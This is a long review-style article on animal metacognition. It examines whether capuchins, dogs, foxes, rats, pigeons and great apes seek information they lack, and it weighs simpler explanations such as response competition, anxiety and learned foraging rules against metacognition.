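According to *Monkey Metacognition Could Generate More Insight* (Hampton, 2019), capuchins are much less likely than rhesus macaques to behave metacognitively in the same situations. One paper it cites, by Paukner, Anderson and Fujita (2006), reported that capuchins searched for food redundantly, which raised the question of whether they lacked metacognition.

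In an experiment by Basile and colleagues (2009), five capuchins chose among four opaque tubes. Four of the monkeys always searched, whether or not they had seen the hiding, and the fifth searched significantly more often when it had not. Jordan and colleagues point out that these capuchins had a lot of training in searching before the test and may have learned to search whenever they saw the apparatus. The Japanese macaques had nearly the opposite training, having learned to choose from memory with the tubes plugged. Training could therefore explain some of the apparent difference between the species.

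Vining and Marsh (2015) gave three capuchins very little training. The monkeys chose between two cups on a transparent shelf and could inspect them by bending down and looking up through it. All three looked more often when they had not seen the reward being hidden, though the difference was statistically significant for only two. Their behaviour was much more variable in other versions of the task, including ones where they could have worked out where the reward was.

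*Information seeking by rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) and capuchin monkeys* (Beran and Smith, 2011) compared the two species on the same computer task. A monkey had to find the match for a sample picture, but a cover hid the sample until the monkey chose to reveal it. Pigeons had failed a similar test because they rarely viewed the sample before trying to find its match. All eight rhesus macaques and all seven capuchins passed, often in their first session. In later tests, only the macaques adapted their information-seeking in varied ways.

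Brady and Hampton summarise this by saying that rhesus monkeys seek information in various computerised situations and capuchins do not. That is a little unfair to the capuchins, which did pass the basic test. But the cover was in plain sight, so a monkey could have passed by learning to remove any cover it saw.

### Do capuchins look in the right place?

Jordan and colleagues tested whether capuchins look where the missing information is. They put three cups on a transparent stand, each with one compartment on top and another underneath. A monkey had to stand up to see into the top compartments and crouch to see into the bottom ones. The best cup had food in both compartments, and the other two had food in only one. Sometimes the monkey watched the experimenter fill one level but didn't see the other being filled, so it needed to peek only into the level it hadn't seen filled.

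The nine capuchins peeked more when the cups were opaque than when they were transparent. But where they peeked depended little on what they had missed. When they had something to find out, they chose the best cup 58% of the time after peeking in the right place and 48% of the time otherwise, but this difference was not reliable.

Jordan and colleagues conclude that capuchins can detect that they lack information without being aware of *what* they lack. Even the first part is uncertain. The monkeys always had the transparent cups first, for up to eight sessions, and then the opaque cups for a single session, so they may have peeked more partly because the cups were new. Also, a monkey can see the food through transparent cups while choosing, whereas on a seen trial in the tube task it has to remember where the food went.

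It is fairer to compare opaque trials on which the monkey watched all of the hiding with opaque trials on which it watched none. In the first experiment, the capuchins stood up to look more often when they had watched none. But many started peeking before the experimenter had finished, so it was unclear what they already knew. Jordan and colleagues then repeated the opaque session, keeping the cups too far away for peeking until all the food was in place, and found no reliable difference. This is weak evidence that the capuchins were insensitive to what they had seen, because each monkey had only four trials of each kind, and three cups with two compartments each are harder to remember than a single tube.

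In another experiment, 16 capuchins had to find the one cup out of four that was both open and contained food. On some trials every cup had food but three had lids, and on others none had lids but only one had food. The monkeys saw the cups before the experimenter rearranged them behind small covers, so they could have known whether to look from above for an open cup or from below for food. They peeked more when the covers were there, but in much the same way on both kinds of trial. They chose correctly on 36% of covered trials, compared with 25% for guessing and 68% when the cups were in full view.

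Jordan and colleagues consider this the first evidence of monkeys selectively seeking information about how an object works. They note that the capuchins peeked even when every cup had food in it, which a monkey looking only for food didn't need to do. But the capuchins peeked in a similar way whatever was missing, so it is hard to tell whether they were looking for an open cup or just behind the covers.

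### Why might capuchins differ from macaques?

Looking may have cost the capuchins so little that it was worthwhile whether or not they knew where the food was. Subias and colleagues varied the effort for their Japanese macaques by changing the height of the apparatus. With the less preferred food, the results were:

| Effort of looking | Looks, ambiguous location | Looks, obvious location | Selectivity |
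|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 92% | 56% | 36 points |
| High | 73% | 29% | 44 points |

When looking took more effort, the monkeys made about half as many needless looks and about a fifth fewer useful ones. The rates themselves mean little, because the researchers chose heights at which each monkey would look fairly often or fairly seldom. The group as a whole became only slightly more selective, but five monkeys cut down mainly on needless looks. Yubisashi, the macaque most like Basile's capuchins, still looked on nearly every trial. According to Subias and colleagues, no earlier tube study with monkeys had varied the effort of looking, so the capuchins that always searched might have been more selective if searching had been harder.

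The stakes may also have been too low. Capuchins tolerate risk well, and some researchers think they use their more demanding abilities only when they are likely to lose something. In the first experiment by Jordan and colleagues, the capuchins got some food whatever they chose. In the experiment with lids, they got nothing if they chose any of three of the four cups, and they still did not match their peeks to the missing information. The low effort of looking and the low stakes could explain why an animal looks too much or too little, but they do not easily explain why it looks in the wrong place.

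Brady and Hampton suggest that capuchins may have less inhibitory control than rhesus macaques. An animal might register that it has enough information and still be slow to stop searching, as Brady and Hampton's macaques may have been when they overshot. But this explanation is too flexible, because poor inhibitory control might also lead an animal to grab a tube without looking. Jordan and colleagues made their capuchins wait five seconds before choosing, which should have reduced the temptation to choose too early, but the monkeys still did not peek where they needed to.

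Weaker monitoring would fit more of the results. Smith, Smith and Beran (2018), in *Not Knowing What One Knows*, regard the capuchins' failure as meaningful, but it doesn't seem to be complete. Jordan and colleagues cite an experiment by Fujita (2009) in which capuchins skipped memory tests more often when they had not seen the sample picture or had to remember it for longer. They suggest that capuchins can tell whether they have a memory but not what is in it. Such an animal would know to uncover a hidden sample but not whether to stand up or crouch, which is roughly the pattern in the two sets of experiments.

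The capuchins may instead have known what they were missing but not which movement would reveal it, a possibility Jordan and colleagues also mention. Hampton leaves open whether capuchins and macaques really differ or whether the tests suit macaques better, and he would like results from more species of both Old World and New World monkeys. Beran and Smith's comparison is the best evidence for a real difference, because both species did the same task and passed its basic version.

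## Why do dogs give mixed results?

In two early studies, dogs did not look for information they lacked. In two later ones, they looked more often when they had not seen where the reward was hidden, although in the more detailed of the two they often still went to the wrong place. The studies differ in what the dogs had to learn beforehand, how far out of their way they had to go to get the information, and which senses they could use. These differences make it hard to tell whether a dog's failure to look was due to a lack of ability or to the particular task.

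### A window and a lever

Bräuer, Call and Tomasello (2004), in *Visual perspective taking in dogs (Canis familiaris) in the presence of barriers*, gave dogs a choice between two wooden boxes, one with food inside. Each box had a transparent window with holes on one side, so a dog could look or sniff inside. The opposite side had a lever, which the dogs had learned to press with a paw to choose the box. A later study of an arctic fox, *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* (Eaton, Billette and Vonk, 2020), reports that ten dogs took part.

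The dogs chose the right box on about 90% of seen trials but only about half of unseen ones. They rarely went to the window on either kind of trial. Bräuer and her colleagues therefore found no evidence that dogs have access to what they themselves have seen. In the same paper, dogs did take account of what a person could see. When someone had forbidden them a piece of food, they distinguished between barriers that hid them from that person and barriers that didn't.

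This could have several explanations, as with the apes that never looked. The dogs may not have registered that they were ignorant. They may also have found it hard not to press a lever that had so often produced food, or the trip round to the window may not have been worth the effort when guessing worked half the time.

### A white side, and a person who points

McMahon, Macpherson and Roberts (2010) taught six dogs that food was always under the one box of four that had a white side. They then turned the boxes. *Information Seeking in Animals* (Roberts, McMillan and colleagues, 2012), a review from the same laboratory, reports that the dogs still chose well after a turn of 45 degrees, when they could see the white side from where they started. At 90 and 135 degrees they did no better than chance, and no dog walked round to look. The dogs chose well again when the experimenters led them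 on a leash to a spot where they could see the white side, but they went back to guessing when they returned to the usual starting place.

The dogs could use the white side once they saw it, but they didn't go and find it. This task requires more of an animal than the tube task does. An ape that bends down sees the food itself, whereas these dogs would have seen only a mark that stood for food, on a side of the box they had never had to search for.

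In the next experiment, seven other dogs could get the information from a person. Before choosing one of three boxes, a dog had to go to one of two people. One, the informant, would then point to the right box, and the other would turn her back. Each dog always had the same informant. The dogs went to the informant on 65% of trials, and then chose the right box 72.6% of the time, compared with 36.3% after going to the other person. Because going to the informant also led to more food, the researchers repeated the experiment with seven new dogs and rewarded them equally often whichever person they went to. These dogs still went to the informant on 62.7% of trials.

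The dogs never saw the food being hidden, so there were no trials with visible hiding for comparison. We therefore can't tell whether they went to the informant *because* they didn't know where the food was. The infants who could ask a parent for help give better evidence on this point, because they asked more often when they had more time to forget.

Roberts and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, sign-tracking, the tendency of animals to approach things that signal food. A pigeon will peck at a light that regularly comes on before food arrives, even if pecking achieves nothing. Similarly, the dogs may have been drawn to the person whose gestures signaled where the food was. If so, a dog would go to the informant even when it already knew the right box. An experimenter could test this by adding trials in which the dog sees where the food is hidden.

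### Two fences with a narrow gap

In *Metacognition in dogs*, Belger and Bräuer (2018) suspected that training had masked the dogs' abilities, and designed a task in which dogs could search more naturally. Two wooden fences, each folded into a V, stood with their points towards the dog. The reward lay just behind one fence's point. The dog chose a fence by walking round it, but could look first by putting its nose to a gap about two centimetres wide at the point. Belger and Bräuer counted this as a check if the dog's mouth was within ten centimetres of the gap and the dog hesitated for at least half a second.

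The first experiment tested 48 pet dogs, half searching for food and half for their favourite toy. Each dog had 24 seen trials and 24 unseen trials. On unseen trials, a curtain blocked the dog's view and the experimenter touched both gaps. The second experiment tested 24 new dogs, with sausage on some trials and dry dog food on others.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 48 | 24 |
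| Reward | Food or toy | Sausage or dry food |
| Checked more on unseen trials | Yes | Yes |
| Correct, seen trials | 94% | 94% |
| Correct, unseen trials | 57% | 52% |
| Correct after checking, seen trials | 95% | 98% |
| Correct after checking, unseen trials | 68% | 60% |
| Individual dogs above chance on unseen trials | 8 | 1 |

In both experiments, the dogs checked more often when they had not seen the hiding, a statistically significant difference (p below 0.001 in the first and 0.008 in the second). This differs from the 2004 result. The dogs apparently did not learn this pattern of checking during the test, since checking became less frequent from the first session to the second in Experiment 1 and did not change reliably in Experiment 2.

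Checking helped the dogs much less than looking down a tube helps an ape. In Experiment 1, it raised their accuracy on unseen trials to 68%, although a clear view through either gap would have been enough for them to choose correctly. Their accuracy across all unseen trials was lower, at 57%, because they often didn't check. If they were right half the time without checking, they must have checked on about two in five unseen trials. In Experiment 2, their 60% accuracy after checking was not reliably better than chance.

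### Seeking information and using it

An animal may seek information at the right times and then fail to use it. Selectivity measures only the seeking, so to measure the use, researchers can check whether the animal then chooses better than chance. The children in Call and Carpenter's study did well on both measures. Rita, a chimpanzee, looked but tended to choose the tube she had just found empty, so she drew the wrong conclusion or none at all.

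Ravens sometimes look for information and then fail to act on it. In *Investigating information seeking in ravens (Corvus corax)*, Lambert and Osvath (2020) gave five ravens 96 trials each with three tubes. The birds looked into at least one tube on 98.4% of ordinary trials in which they had not seen the food being hidden, and on 93.4% of trials in which they had. This is a difference of only 5 percentage points, although they looked more times per trial when they had not seen the hiding. They usually found the food, but on about one trial in nine they chose a tube they had already seen was empty, and a few times they chose an empty tube after seeing the food in another.

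The dogs in Experiment 2 sought information selectively, but there is little sign that they used what they found. The gap may have given them too little information. *Dogs Know When They Don't Know*, a press release about the study from the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History, suggests instead that the dogs may have been too excited to stop themselves from going round the nearest fence, even when they had noticed that the reward was probably not there.

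Some of the checks may also have been hesitation rather than searching. A dog that doesn't know which way to go may slow down in front of a fence, and a half-second pause close to the gap would count as a check. Such pauses would be more common on unseen trials but would not make the dog more accurate, which is the pattern Belger and Bräuer found in Experiment 2. In Experiment 1, however, the dogs chose better than chance after checking, so at least some of those checks must have given them information.

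Belger and Bräuer also report that in about 5% of cases, dogs checked the empty fence and then went directly to the other one. They interpret this as choice by exclusion. But with only two fences, a dog that learned nothing from its check would sometimes do the same by chance. A rate of 5% is too low to show that the dogs inferred where the reward was.

### Do dogs check more after a longer wait?

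In the third experiment, 25 new dogs always saw where the food went but had to wait before they could fetch it. If they checked because they were unsure, they should have checked more as their memory faded.

| Wait | Correct | Checked |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 94% | 28% |
| 20 seconds | 95% | 27% |
| 60 seconds | 91% | 31% |
| 120 seconds | 91% | 35% |

The dogs became slightly less accurate after longer waits, but their increase in checking was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). Belger and Bräuer conclude that dogs search less flexibly than the apes Call tested, which looked more after longer waits.

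However, they acknowledge that there may have been a ceiling effect, where scores are so close to the maximum that a change in conditions can barely affect them. The dogs remembered the place so well that even two minutes of waiting created little doubt. Suppose, as in the earlier example with the tubes, that the food is worth 10 units and the effort of a check takes away 1. Even if a check always revealed the food, it would gain only (1 − 0.94) × 10 = 0.6 units after five seconds and (1 − 0.91) × 10 = 0.9 units after two minutes. Both gains are smaller than the 1 unit lost, so a dog that weighed gain against effort perfectly would not check in either case.

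Belger and Bräuer reply that the apes were about as accurate as the dogs and still looked more after a delay. This is a fair point, but an ape that looks down a tube can see exactly where the food is. When the dogs in the other two experiments relied only on a check, they were right 60% to 68% of the time, so a dog with a fairly good memory had less to gain from checking than an ape did. The rise from 28% to 35% may also have been real but too small to detect with 25 dogs.

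The ceiling effect doesn't explain why the dogs checked on more than a quarter of trials after only five seconds, when they almost always knew where the food was. They may have been reassuring themselves, as Belger and Bräuer suggest for the seen trials of Experiment 2, or they may have formed a habit of sniffing at the gap. Either would make their checking a poor measure of their uncertainty.

### Was it the training?

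Belger and Bräuer think that dogs in the earlier studies chose automatically because they had learned to press a lever or go for a white box. This may be right, but looking also took less effort in their 2018 study, and the dogs may have looked more just for that reason. A dog heading for one of the fences could check it with a brief stop on the way. In the 2004 study the window was on the far side of the box from the lever, and in the 2010 study a dog had to walk round the boxes to see the white side.

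The dogs in the 2018 study had also had some training. They practised going round the fences to the reward, and before the test each dog had to do this without checking on at least four trials in which it had seen the reward being hidden. They had therefore practised what a selective dog should do on seen trials. The unseen trials had a curtain, which made them less like the practice. This practice may explain some of the difference in checking between seen and unseen trials, much as the Japanese macaques may have benefited from learning to choose from memory before their test.

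Royka, Johnston and Santos (2020), in *Metacognition in canids*, provide independent evidence of selective looking. They tested dogs and dingoes, which are not domesticated, using an apparatus with a window-like section in the middle. Both were more likely to look through it when they did not already know where the treat was. As with the macaques and their V-shaped tubes, the animals might also have gone to the middle because they had no reason to prefer either side. But the result makes it less likely that the selective checking found in 2018 was produced by the particular apparatus used.

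### Smell, toys and the person in the room

Dogs might do badly in these tests because the tests were designed for animals that rely on sight. In the third experiment, Belger and Bräuer put thick mats in front of the gaps on some trials to prevent checking. The dogs checked as often as before and were just as successful, and Belger and Bräuer conclude that they were mainly using smell. The dogs' success is not good evidence for this, because they had seen the food being hidden on every trial and could have found it from memory. They also still put their noses to the blocked gaps, which is better evidence, though they could have done this out of habit.

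If dogs search by smell, an observer may miss some of their searching. A dog can gather information by sniffing as it walks past a fence, without stopping for half a second. But the dogs were right on only 52% to 57% of unseen trials, so they can't have learned much from smells in the air before reaching the fences. Smell also doesn't explain the 2004 failure, since those windows had holes to sniff through. A reliance on smell may help explain why no dog walked round the boxes to find the white side, which could be identified only by sight. Bräuer (2021), in *Perspectives on Dog–Human Interactions*, calls for more smell-based studies of dog cognition.

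The type of reward made some difference. In the first experiment, dogs searching for their toy chose more accurately than dogs searching for food, and six of the eight dogs that individually beat chance on unseen trials were searching for a toy. Dogs searching for a toy also tended to check more, although the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054). But the toy did not detectably increase checking more on unseen trials than on seen ones, so it may have made the dogs more thorough in general without making them more selective about when to check.

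The toy's advantage has several possible explanations. It was bigger than a piece of food, so it may have been easier to detect through the gap, and the dogs had probably had more practice at looking for it. Belger and Bräuer also suggest that food made the dogs too impatient to check, since they went round the fences faster for food than for toys.

The second experiment gives only limited support to this idea. The dogs went faster for sausage than for dry food, so they knew which was there, but they checked equally often for both. If eagerness alone prevented checking, they should have checked less often for sausage. However, dogs also have more reason to check when the reward is better, and the two effects could have cancelled out. Equal checking therefore doesn't show that the dogs didn't care which food they might miss.

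Dogs may also rely on people for information that an ape would get for itself. The preference for an informant fits this, as does Bräuer's 2021 assessment that dogs are outstanding at communicating with people but no better than other social mammals at metacognition. In the fence task, two experimenters were in the room, looking at the floor to avoid giving cues. Belger and Bräuer recorded the dogs' choices, checks and speed, but not whether they looked to a person for help, so a dog that did would have appeared not to be seeking information. However, dingoes also looked through the window, so domestication is not necessary for selective looking.

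### A fox, some rats and some pigeons

Eaton and colleagues tested a single arctic fox, Burton, who was about 13 years old. Arctic foxes bury food and have to find it again, so they might benefit from monitoring their own memory. Burton had to choose one of two compartments in a box, and could rear up on his hind legs to look in through the top. He looked on only two of 48 trials, and on both he had seen the food being hidden. But he chose correctly 71% of the time whether or not he had seen the hiding, so he may have been smelling the food or seeing it through small gaps in the wood, which would have left him little reason to look.

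Eaton and colleagues then used three wastebaskets with windows at the back. Burton never looked in any of the 12 trials, and he found the food a third of the time, as expected from guessing. By then he was in pain from a spinal disease, which would have made walking round the baskets harder, and we can't learn much about foxes from one sick animal.

Rats and pigeons have done better when choosing between an informative option and an uninformative one than when they had to look for information unprompted. Roberts and colleagues trained five rats in a T-shaped maze where a black or white panel showed which way to turn for food. They then gradually hid the panel behind a barrier. The rats could have reared up to look over it, but none did, and with the panel fully hidden they chose correctly half the time. In another maze, nine rats could choose between a side where panels showed the way to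 the food and a side where the panels gave no information about where it was. They chose the informative side on 88.9% of free-choice trials, even though food had been equally frequent on both sides during training.

These rats, like the dogs with the two people, had no trials on which they already knew the answer, and Roberts and colleagues offer the same explanation based on signals of food. *Rats did not show evidence of prospective information-seeking* (Iwasaki and Taniuchi, 2023) describes stronger evidence from Kirk, McMillan and Roberts (2014). Pressing a lever gave rats a food pellet and turned on a light showing where a second pellet was. The rats kept pressing after the researchers stopped giving the first pellet, and they pressed more in a maze with eight arms than in one with two. The light was more useful in the eight-arm maze because a guess was much less likely to succeed there.

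Iwasaki and Taniuchi tested whether rats gather information that they will need later. Four rats could explore two areas, each with an object marking the cup that held food. In one area the object stayed in place for the test, but in the other the experimenters removed it, so the rat had to remember where it had been. If the rats were gathering information for later, they should have spent longer on the object that was going to be removed. At first all four did the opposite, by about a second on average, and after 64 more trials each there was still no reliable difference. Yet exploring that object was useful, since in the first experiment the rats chose correctly on 57% of memory tests when they had explored it and 22% when they had not, with 25% expected from guessing. This task is harder than the tube task because the rat has to prepare for future ignorance.

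Pigeons seem to care more about avoiding a delay than about knowing the answer. In an experiment that Roberts and colleagues describe, pigeons could go directly to a test and be right half the time, or first view a picture for five seconds and be right about 90% of the time. They almost always skipped the picture. When the researchers made the direct route take longer than viewing the picture, the birds came to prefer the picture, but they went back to guessing once the direct route was quick again.

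Roberts and colleagues then ran a new experiment with ten pigeons. For five of them, pecking a central key revealed a colour that showed which side key would produce food. For the other five, the colour was meaningless. Once the researchers stopped rewarding pecks at the central key, both groups mostly ignored it. The researchers then required 20 pecks for each choice of a side key and made choosing a side key directly take as long as pecking the central key first. The birds with the informative colour then pecked the central key on 87.5% of trials, compared with 30.6% for the others.

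## Can a simpler rule explain why animals look?

No single simple rule explains all the results with apes, but a combination of two comes close. Critics have proposed five explanations that don't require metacognition. An animal might search until it sees the food, or look because it enjoys seeing food. It might look only when it has no stronger urge to reach (response competition). It might look because it is anxious, or because years of foraging have taught it when peering into holes is useful. Most of these explanations predict more looking on unseen trials than on seen ones, as metacognition does, so the basic tube task can't distinguish between them.

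Call's 2010 study of 26 apes is the main attempt to test whether a simpler rule can explain why animals look. In three experiments, he varied whether the apes could hear the food, how awkward it was to look, how long they waited and how good the food was.

### Searching until the food is in sight

One simple rule is to reach for food if you know where it is and otherwise to look around until you see some. Researchers call this generalised search. It predicts that the animal will stop searching only when it sees the food.

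Call tested this with sound. Sixteen chimpanzees, gorillas and bonobos had the usual seen and unseen trials, plus a third kind in which the experimenter hid the food behind a screen, removed the screen, and shook each tube in turn with his hands over the ends. Only the tube with the food rattled. An ape that understood the rattle could choose correctly without seeing the food, but an ape following the rule would still look.

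Call knew which apes could use such a noise, because all 16 had taken part in an earlier study where they had to find food by the sound it made in a cup. The seven that had succeeded looked less often after hearing the tubes shaken than on ordinary unseen trials. The nine that had failed showed no reliable difference.

This comparison is clever because both groups heard the same rattle, but the result is fragile. Across all 16 apes, the rattle made no reliable difference to looking. The effect appeared when Call separated the two groups and pooled the data from two arrangements of the tubes. Its p value of 0.023 comes from a one-tailed test and would be about 0.047 on a two-tailed test. When he compared the groups directly, they differed after the shaking in one arrangement but not in the other.

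Rosati, Felsche and colleagues, in *Flexible information-seeking in chimpanzees*, tested the same rule by changing what the animal had to find out. Twelve chimpanzees at a sanctuary in the Republic of Congo chose between two bowls, which they could see into only by standing or climbing up. On some trials, one bowl held a piece of banana and the other was empty. On others, the second bowl held cucumber, which chimpanzees like much less. On the cucumber trials, the chimpanzee saw the experimenter put something into both bowls. It therefore knew where to find food, so a rule about finding food gave it no reason to look.

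The chimpanzees looked on 58% of trials when they had not seen which food went where and 19% when they had. Whether they were missing the food's location or its identity made no reliable difference. When they had not seen which food went where, they chose correctly 92% of the time after looking and 52% without looking.

Rosati and colleagues picked these 12 chimpanzees because they had looked often in an earlier test, so the result may not apply to chimpanzees in general. With so few animals, the study could also have missed a small difference between the two kinds of trial. But generalised search wrongly predicts hardly any looking when both bowls contain food. A defender of this rule could change it to "search until you see the best food available", which would also explain why some chimpanzees kept lifting lids with a pipe after finding a food they liked less.

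### Choosing a tube without looking inside

An animal that searches until it sees the food should never choose an uninspected tube by exclusion, but apes sometimes do. In Call and Carpenter's first experiment, apes whose first look was into an empty tube chose the other one without inspecting it in 26.8% of trials. With three tubes, chimpanzees that had found two empty chose the third without inspecting it in 13.9% of trials, and children did so in 4.6%.

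Call treats these choices as evidence against generalised search, but two apes may account for much of the larger figure. Chantek always stopped after one look, and another orangutan, Teriang, did so about half the time, whether the tube was empty or blocked with cardboard. If 26.8% is the average of the six apes' individual rates, these two could account for up to (100 + 50) / 6 = 25 percentage points of it. Their stopping did not depend on the tube being empty, so it is poor evidence that they had worked out where the food was. Choosing the other tube doesn't require much reasoning either, since an ape that avoids a tube it has just seen to be empty has only one left.

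Showing the animal where the food is *not* before it decides whether to look is more informative. Marsh and MacDonald did this in 2012 with three orangutans, which could look up at the cups from below through a transparent surface. According to Rosati and colleagues, the orangutans looked more when several cups were opaque than when only one was. With one opaque cup, they could work out that the food was under it because they could see that the transparent cups were empty. Subias and colleagues note that two of the three reduced unnecessary looking in this way.

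Monkeys given the option of looking first have done so even when they could have inferred where the food was. Marsh tested lion-tailed macaques in 2014, and Vining and Marsh tested capuchins a year later. According to Marsh, both species had shown that they could find food by exclusion. Generalised search predicts that they would look anyway. Marsh raises another possibility, that monkeys know what they have seen while apes also know what they have inferred.

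The monkeys may also have had good reason to check, since an inference can be less reliable than having seen the food go in, and looking took little effort.

The comparison between apes and monkeys is also uneven. In their review, Subias and colleagues point out that tests of macaques have used three or four hiding places, and that apes use exclusion less as the number increases. Gorillas faced with four tubes did not use exclusion to end their searches early. The number of hiding places can't explain the capuchins' poor results, though, because they had only two cups to choose from.

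### Is seeing the food a reward in itself?

If animals enjoy the sight of food, they might look into a tube just to see it. This would explain why apes often look when they don't need to. According to Call, they looked on about 35% of seen trials in earlier experiments. When the apes in his third experiment looked on a seen trial, they nearly always looked first into the tube with the food. Like the Japanese macaques, they could have been looking for pleasure or to double-check that the food was there.

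Without some further assumption, the pleasure of seeing food can't explain why apes consistently look more often on unseen trials than on seen ones. The food is just as nice to look at on seen trials, and the ape also knows which tube to look into. An ape that looked only because it enjoyed seeing food should therefore look at least as often on seen trials.

Even so, an experiment by Rosati and colleagues suggests that chimpanzees don't look only to make better choices. The experimenter showed six chimpanzees in Uganda a preferred food and some cucumber, then moved one of the two into a bowl, using either an open hand or a closed hand that hid the food. There was no other bowl, so looking could not help them choose. The chimpanzees looked into the bowl on 62.5% of trials when they had not seen which food went in and 37.5% when they had. On later trials they could choose a second bowl, which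 contained a peanut, so looking could help them decide. They looked on 64.6% of these trials when they had not seen which food went into the first bowl, almost the same rate as when there was only one bowl.

The chimpanzees looked even when the answer could not improve their choice, so improving the choice cannot be their only reason for looking. Pleasure at seeing food doesn't fully explain their behaviour either, because they looked less when they already knew what was in the bowl. They may just have been curious about what they were going to get. But habit could also account for some of the useless looks, since the six animals had practised looking in earlier sessions.

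### The pull to reach

According to the response competition hypothesis, an animal facing the tubes tends both to reach for the food and to explore. If it saw the food go into a tube, it is strongly drawn to that tube and reaches for it. Otherwise, no tube attracts it much, so it looks around. On this account, the animal need not check its memory or notice that it doesn't know where the food is.

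This explanation can account for more of Call's results than one might expect. In his second experiment, 24 apes always saw the food go into a tube, then waited 5, 20, 60 or 120 seconds before choosing. They could look inside the tubes on half the trials, while on the rest small wooden blocks stopped them from looking, so their accuracy reflected what they remembered. As the wait became longer, accuracy fell and looking increased, with a correlation of −0.99 between the two.

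That correlation covers only four points, one for each delay, and any two quantities that change steadily over time will be almost perfectly correlated across four points. It therefore doesn't show that the apes looked on the particular trials where they had forgotten. The increase in looking was clear, but the published test statistic for the fall in accuracy gives a p value of about 0.095, and Call counts it as significant only because he had predicted its direction. Even after a two-minute delay, the apes' first looks went to the correct tube more often than chance, so they must often have looked while still remembering where the food was.

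Response competition predicts the same increase, because a fading memory of the food's location would pull the ape less strongly towards one tube.

The effect of effort is also compatible with the simpler rule. Call's first experiment used straight tubes, which the apes could look into by bending down, and angled tubes, which also required them to lean sideways and strain their eyes. The table gives the median percentage of trials on which the apes looked.

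| | Seen, straight | Seen, angled | Unseen, straight | Unseen, angled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five gorillas | 0% | 0% | 17% | 8% |
| Seven chimpanzees | 58% | 25% | 100% | 92% |
| Four bonobos | 63% | 25% | 100% | 100% |

Call reports that looking fell overall by 41% on seen trials and 12% on unseen ones. He concludes that the apes knew when they did not need to look. Subias and colleagues likewise argue that if response competition explained the looking, extra effort should affect both kinds of trial equally.

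A simpler rule, that the ape acts on whichever tendency is stronger, could explain why needless looks disappear first when looking becomes harder. Suppose the tendency to look has a strength of 5, and the tendency to reach has a strength of 4 on seen trials and 1 on unseen trials. The ape looks on both. If the awkward angle lowers the tendency to look from 5 to 3, the ape reaches on seen trials and still looks on unseen ones, although it has not judged any look to be needless. The chimpanzees and bonobos also looked into the straight tubes on nearly all unseen trials, so their tendency to look may have been much stronger than their tendency to reach on those trials.

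Varying the quality of the food is a better test. With the same numbers, suppose an ape is keener to reach for a grape than for a piece of carrot, so its tendency to reach on seen trials rises from 4 to 6. Under the simpler rule, the ape should look less often when the food is a grape. If it is trying to avoid a mistake, it should look more often, because a mistake would lose it a better food.

In his third experiment, Call showed 21 apes either a grape or a less attractive piece of orange or carrot before putting it into a tube. The apes looked more often for the grape on both seen and unseen trials (p = 0.009 for each). Their first looks on seen trials were about equally accurate for both foods, so they had not simply forgotten where the grape was. They also found the two foods equally well under opaque cups, where they couldn't look first.

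The orangutans that Marsh and MacDonald tested behaved similarly. They looked more often when the researchers doubled the reward, and when the food could be under any of four containers rather than two, which makes a wrong guess more likely. Response competition can explain the effect of the number of containers, since no single container attracts the animal much when there are four. It can't explain the effect of the larger reward.

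Unlike with the apes, Subias and colleagues found that offering wild Japanese macaques a better food, a peanut instead of sweet potato or carrot, had no reliable effect on how often the group looked. The largest difference, 37% of trials for a peanut and 29% for the other foods, came when looking took a lot of effort and the monkeys knew where the food was. Four monkeys tended to look more often when offered a peanut, while two looked significantly less often for a peanut when they did not know its location. These results don't support response competition, but they provide little evidence against it.

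Researchers can also remove the competition by separating the judgement from the choice. Subias and colleagues' review describes chimpanzees that answered a memory question on a computer and then had to walk to a food dispenser before finding out whether they were right. They set off more often after correct answers, even though they had nothing left to reach for. Orangutans and gorillas did less well when they could decline a memory test. When they had to decide before the test, only one animal in each experiment declined appropriately. Competition may therefore partly explain why the apes did better when they could decline during the test.

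The food result doesn't completely rule out response competition, because the two explanations, response competition and pleasure, can be combined. Subias and colleagues suggest in their review that apes may look more for better food because it is nicer to see, while response competition still determines when they look. In the numerical example, the grape might raise the tendency to reach from 4 to 6 and the tendency to look from 5 to 7, so looking would still be stronger. Call objected to the pleasure explanation because the apes looked at good food more often on unseen trials than on seen trials. This doesn't count against the combined explanation, because the pull to reach would suppress looking on seen trials.

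### What anxiety can still explain

An ape might look because it is anxious about losing the food. Call grants that this explains more of his results than the other rival explanations do. An ape should be more anxious when its memory is fading or when it could lose a grape. Hearing the food rattle should calm an ape that understands the sound.

Call objects mainly that anxiety can't explain why apes look less often when the tubes are at an awkward angle. Changing the angle presumably doesn't make an ape less anxious, so if anxiety caused the looking, the ape should look just as often. But this only rules out anxiety strong enough to make an ape look however much effort it takes. A slightly anxious ape might be willing to bend down but not to twist sideways as well, while a very anxious one might do both. If apes are only slightly anxious when they have seen where the food was hidden, this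 would produce the pattern Call found.

Call adds that the ape may not be anxious when it chooses, but may instead anticipate feeling anxious about missing the food. This would involve comparing its present state with a possible future one, which is much more sophisticated than reacting to a feeling. However, the experiments can't show which happened, or whether the apes were anxious at all. The only evidence of anxiety is the looking it is supposed to explain, because Call recorded the apes' choices and looks but not signs of stress, such as scratching.

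Call also points out that the ape's anxiety must depend on what information it has, or it would not be anxious on the right trials. He suggests that this might require some metacognition. That doesn't follow, because missing information could make an animal anxious without the animal thinking about what it lacks.

### Rules learned from foraging

The apes had years of experience finding food before the experiment. They could have learned that peering into a hole helps when food has disappeared and wastes time when they have just seen where it went. Call argues that learned cues alone don't easily explain why effort and food quality affect looking. But foraging animals constantly choose between food that is easy or hard to get, and between good and poor food, so a rule they learned while foraging could well include both effort and quality.

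Narrower rules, such as looking whenever a screen appears, are easier to test. The 12 chimpanzees in Congo had plenty of opportunity to learn this rule, because they needed to look whenever the screen appeared in their practice trials. In 44 of the 112 trials on which they looked, they began before the experimenter had finished putting the food in, and in 37 of these they could not see what went where. Some of the chimpanzees may therefore have been reacting to the procedure.

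But the banana-and-cucumber trials had no screen. The experimenter hid the food in her closed hand, and the chimpanzees looked about as often as they did with a screen. The learned rule would have to cover closed hands as well to explain this, and it would have to be broader still to cover the apes that looked over a barrier to find the longest stick.

A learned rule can always be broadened to fit another result, but the broader it becomes, the closer it gets to "look when you lack the answer", which is the behaviour it was supposed to explain. Finding that apes use learned cues would also not settle whether they are metacognitive, because, as Subias and colleagues note in their review, people may also rely on external cues when judging their own knowledge.

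### Looking again when the evidence conflicts

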